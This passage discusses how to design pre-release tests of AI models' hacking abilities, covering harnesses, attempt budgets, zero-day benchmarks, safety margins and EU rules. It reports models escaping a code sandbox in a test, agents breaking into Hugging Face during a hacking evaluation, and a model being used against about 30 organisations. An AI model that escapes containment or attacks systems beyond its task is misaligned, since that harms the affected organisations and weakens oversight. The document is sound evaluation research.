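Specifying the attacker takes almost no effort and determines much of the rest of the test's design, because a novice and a state hacking team would get very different results from the same model. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research already allow. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon model on Hack The Box, a site that hosts practice machines and networks. The model first worked alone, then received extra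 information where it had failed, and finally worked with a person.

The team concluded that the model would not enable even moderately skilled people to find and exploit valuable new flaws. That is enough to assess the threshold, which concerns novices, since a novice is unlikely to manage what a more skilled person could not. It is little evidence of how much the model would help experts, such as the group that used Claude against about 30 organisations.

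The assumed attacker also determines whether a test should include further training. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumed an attacker who is not an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain the model to remove refusals or improve its hacking. That assumption is risky for a model that anyone can download, because one expert can retrain it and share the result. Meta says it intends to explore such training in future tests.

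Developers should test models with tools that the chosen attacker could build or download. Meta gave Code World Model only a command line and Python, and acknowledges that the model might have done better with richer tools. With ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, it solved 10 of 40, while gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, solved 11. Meta judged the cyber risk "moderate" because its model did no better overall than other open models. That comparison holds only if better tools would help all of them about equally, but the Naptime tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

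The AI company Reflection is more explicit about the harness in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with its first downloadable model. It ran Beam on 50 of Irregular's private challenges, allowing up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Reflection calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". It had not tuned its harness, Mirror, for security work, and thought a stronger one could raise the score materially. It still rated the cyber risk "Limited", arguing that Beam's results fell too steeply between medium and hard challenges for a better harness to change the overall assessment.

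Beam's results give some reason to suspect that the harness caused some of its failures. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that lacked skill would tend to fail the hard challenges first. With so few challenges, this may be chance, but reading the five failed attempts at easy ones would be a quick way to check.

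Irregular's separate test supports Reflection's rating. Beam's average scores for each category of individual task ranged from 43% to 60%, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios.

A good harness can take weeks of engineering, though a developer can start from a public one. Realistic tests also need strong isolation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. AISI had to investigate an incident during an exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges.

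### Attempts and spending

The number of attempts in a test should depend on what the attacker can afford. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for one range attempt of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 could therefore make about ten attempts with Opus or 700 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a test that gives both models ten attempts doesn't reflect what that attacker could do.

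Long attempts also leave less money for repeated ones. On The Last Ones, AISI averaged GPT-5.3-Codex's results over 10 runs up to 10 million tokens, but over only 5 runs up to 100 million.

Meta stopped each attempt after 15 minutes, explaining that successful attempts usually finished well before then and that more time added almost nothing. Reporting this is useful because it shows readers that the score had levelled off, but the finding holds only for that model and harness. A stronger model with better tools may use far more time. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours.

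### Open-ended search in real systems

One of the scenarios Meta considered for Code World Model was the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, but none of its tests required the model to find an unknown flaw in such software. OpenAI's published tests of o3 had the same gap. A test that has the model search for flaws nobody planted would fill it.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built for this purpose. The benchmark gives the model a real product, such as a phone, a browser or a database, and a goal, such as reading a file that belongs to another app. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. It fixes the product's setup, the goal, and the model's starting access, tools and budget, so that different models face the same task. Reaching the goal reveals a hidden flag.

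The goal makes the test more informative than a hunt for bugs, because a flaw in a program's source code may be in a part that users never switch on, or an attacker may be unable to reach it. Irregular also argues that finds such as Heelan's are hard to compare across models, because they depend on the target, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. On the older tests, it solved 7 of 11 multi-stage scenarios and all 22 individual tasks of medium or hard difficulty. For FrontierCyber, Irregular reported results from whichever harness performed best, which comes closer to what outsiders do than using a single untuned harness.

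Some of the 19 successes involved serious flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol found a zero-day in a widely used database that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced person several days. Another zero-day let a malicious phone app read, change or delete other apps' files. However, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, so this ability was not new.

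In another challenge, the model had to escape from a code sandbox. It noticed a fix that the software's developers had added to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still lacked the fix, and the model had a working exploit within five hours of the fix appearing. Users received the fixed version four days later. A test on an old copy of the software, without access to its later public history, would have missed the model's ability to turn a newly published fix into an exploit.

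OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. Irregular's results fit that rating because the model found and exploited important flaws but struggled against hardened targets and in longer operations.

Zero Energy applies the same idea to a whole network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers analysed likely attacks and had experts review its security. Both Astra models broke in on every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

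Because no route was planted, AISI could also see how the models searched. It says both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", including testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen such research on its earlier ranges.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets, so a developer should define "hardened" before testing.

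Because of the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, the models started much like an intruder already inside the network, though without a password. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

Most of the effort in such tests goes into building them. Twelve solutions by GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000 at the median cost of $168 each, but AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. FrontierCyber needs racks of physical devices, a way to reset them after each run, and experts to judge partial successes. The testers also have to report every new flaw to the product's maker.

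### Outside testers

A developer's own staff may all overlook the same harness or prompt, so outsiders should try to beat their score. To show that a developer has underestimated a model, outsiders need to run the developer's own challenges, as Project Zero did with Meta's. Irregular and Reflection both tested Beam on Irregular's challenges, but their published results can't be compared directly because Reflection counted solved challenges, while Irregular gave average success rates by category.

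A developer could give several teams its challenges and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and pay them for each point they add to the score. The developer would have to fund and administer the prizes, and would risk leaking both the challenges and the model. The teams would also need time, which is scarce before a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17. Four days were enough to show that the model could solve Zero Energy, but would leave little time to improve a harness after a failure.

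### How better tests still go wrong

Good tests can quickly become too easy. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use. Once a model solves every run, the success rate cannot show further progress, though time and cost still can. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

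Published solutions can also inflate scores, because a model may remember them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws from the previous three months. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

FrontierCyber is exposed to this too, because a zero-day becomes public knowledge once the software's maker fixes it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol first solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) and later 34 of 226 (15%), but the set of challenges had changed, so the higher score doesn't show that the model improved.

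A model can also fail because it won't attempt a task. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a challenge instead of carrying out the steps, which may partly explain its score of 0% on the hard Cybench challenges. Krishna and colleagues may have met the same problem when Amazon's model came up against access controls. They described its restraint as responsible security practice. That restraint may be welcome in a product, but it doesn't show whether the model could have got past the controls.

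Testers should switch refusals off, because an attacker may be able to remove them. Leaving them on could even produce the wrong ranking, with Astra looking weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol despite being more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%.

Developers can also tune a harness to a benchmark. If they try dozens of prompts on the same challenges and keep the best, the score will overstate what the harness achieves on new tasks. In a safety test this error is fairly harmless, because it makes the model look more dangerous, but it becomes harmful if developers assume they have elicited the model well in general. ARTEMIS, for example, helped GPT-5 greatly on a real university network but hardly at all on Cybench. Developers could measure the overstatement by keeping some challenges out of the tuning and testing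 on those.

Real software also has no answer key. When a model finds nothing, testers can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand from features such as the product's defences and how closely experts have already examined it. These estimates are rough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on the same version of the benchmark:

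| Estimated difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. These results suggest that the difficulty scale is unreliable, so the zeros in the last row are weaker evidence of a capability limit than they would otherwise be.

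Partial successes help fill the gap. For instance, Irregular may install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If a model that is supposed to be confined to the browser mentions that name, it has probably obtained information the browser should not reveal. In BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues instead developed a general way to recognise newly detected flaws of any type.

### How large the margin should be

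A developer could object that no test before release can match thousands of users working for months. As far as the number of attempts goes, this is correct. Suppose that a model fails to find a flaw in all 300 of a developer's runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If users then make 10,000 similar runs, about 100 could succeed. To be 95% confident that users had at most a 5% chance of one or more successes, the developer would need almost 60 times as many runs as all the users together. Developers can't practically run enough tests to promise that nobody will find a zero-day with the model. Their verdicts should instead cover something that tests can put a bound on, such as the success rate or the cost of each working exploit.

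The objection is weaker on other points. Developers can run a great many attempts, as OpenAI did when its agents built 948 Linux exploits in 30 hours. They can also retrain their own models and turn off refusals. Before release, they cannot reproduce the full variety of users' skills and targets or test with tools that nobody has built yet, so the margin mainly has to cover these two gaps.

The developer's own record would be the best guide to the size of the safety margin. For each earlier model, the developer would compare the score before release with the best score anyone later obtained on the same test. Suppose the gaps were 8, 12, 15 and 25 percentage points, and a score of 70% counts as crossing the threshold. Using the largest gap, the developer would treat any score of 45% or more as a possible crossing. With only four earlier models, the next gap could easily be larger.

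A margin cannot make up for a bad test. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score from 0.05 to 1.00, and the 0.95 margin needed to cover that difference would make almost every result a warning. The developer has to improve the harness first, then use the margin to cover the remaining gap between its own results and what outsiders achieve.

The developer can add the effect of expected price changes separately, unless the earlier gaps already include it. In AISI's illustrative example, each doubling of the token budget added a little over 5 points. If falling prices let attackers use eight times as many tokens in a year, those three doublings would add about 16 points. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the budgets AISI tested.

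If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the margin has to last just until the next retest, because the developer can add safeguards later. A developer that releases the weights cannot take them back, so open-weight models such as Beam and Code World Model need a larger margin than a hosted model with the same score.

Looking very far ahead is less useful when testing a hosted model, because attackers may soon be able to download a comparable one. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched the best models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. The Decoder puts the gap on The Last Ones at about seven months.

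A larger margin also restricts more models that are below the threshold, which burdens legitimate users in the same way as OpenAI's precautionary ratings. Better tests would reduce this burden by narrowing the elicitation gap, which allows a smaller margin.

### Fixing the pass mark and retesting

A developer that chooses the pass mark after seeing the score can explain away almost any result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they wrote for chemical and biological tests but think would be easy to extend to hacking. Developers who follow it state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance.

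For a hacking test, a developer might write that it will treat a model as High if the model builds working exploits for at least 5 of 40 current programs, without human help and for less than $1,000 each. It should also say which result would clear the model, and take precautions if the result falls between the two. This is inexpensive but considerably limits the developer's discretion, since it must either keep a badly chosen threshold or publicly justify changing it. If the details would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body that can publish its own statement.

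The standard also calls for predictions about the near future, which make a developer's mistakes visible. For example, in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. A developer that planned its tests around the earlier figure would have run out of hard tasks sooner than it expected.

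After release, any of these events would be a good reason to retest:

- Someone publishes a harness that raises the score of this model, or a similar one, by more than the margin.
- Outsiders report a working exploit for a well-defended target, or a series of finds across several targets.
- Prices fall far enough for the same attacker to afford several times as many attempts.
- The developer gives the model new tools or lets it work for longer.

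A single zero-day may justify a retest even when it doesn't contradict the verdict, because it can reveal a skill that the original tests left out. The developer has to keep the old model and test environment available, but the runs can be inexpensive. Irregular retested GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which gave it both a current result for the older model and a fair comparison. Developers could retest an older model in this way with every release.

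### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Developers must also allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. They may use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception should rarely apply to hacking tests, because a weak test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

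After release, a developer must still update its report on a model if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable. An outsider's harness or finding could therefore trigger a reassessment even if no one has been harmed. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

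The Code doesn't specify a pass mark or a number of attempts for hacking tests. Jan and Charbel, in *A call for better risk modelling*, point out that it often asks for "state-of-the-art" or "appropriate" methods instead of specific practices. They see this as an opportunity, because researchers can raise the Code's requirements by developing better methods. A public harness that greatly improves models' scores could raise them.

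Few developers fall under these rules. The chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it could harm innovation in Europe. The Act still applies to any Meta model it classes as a systemic risk, but Meta must show compliance another way.
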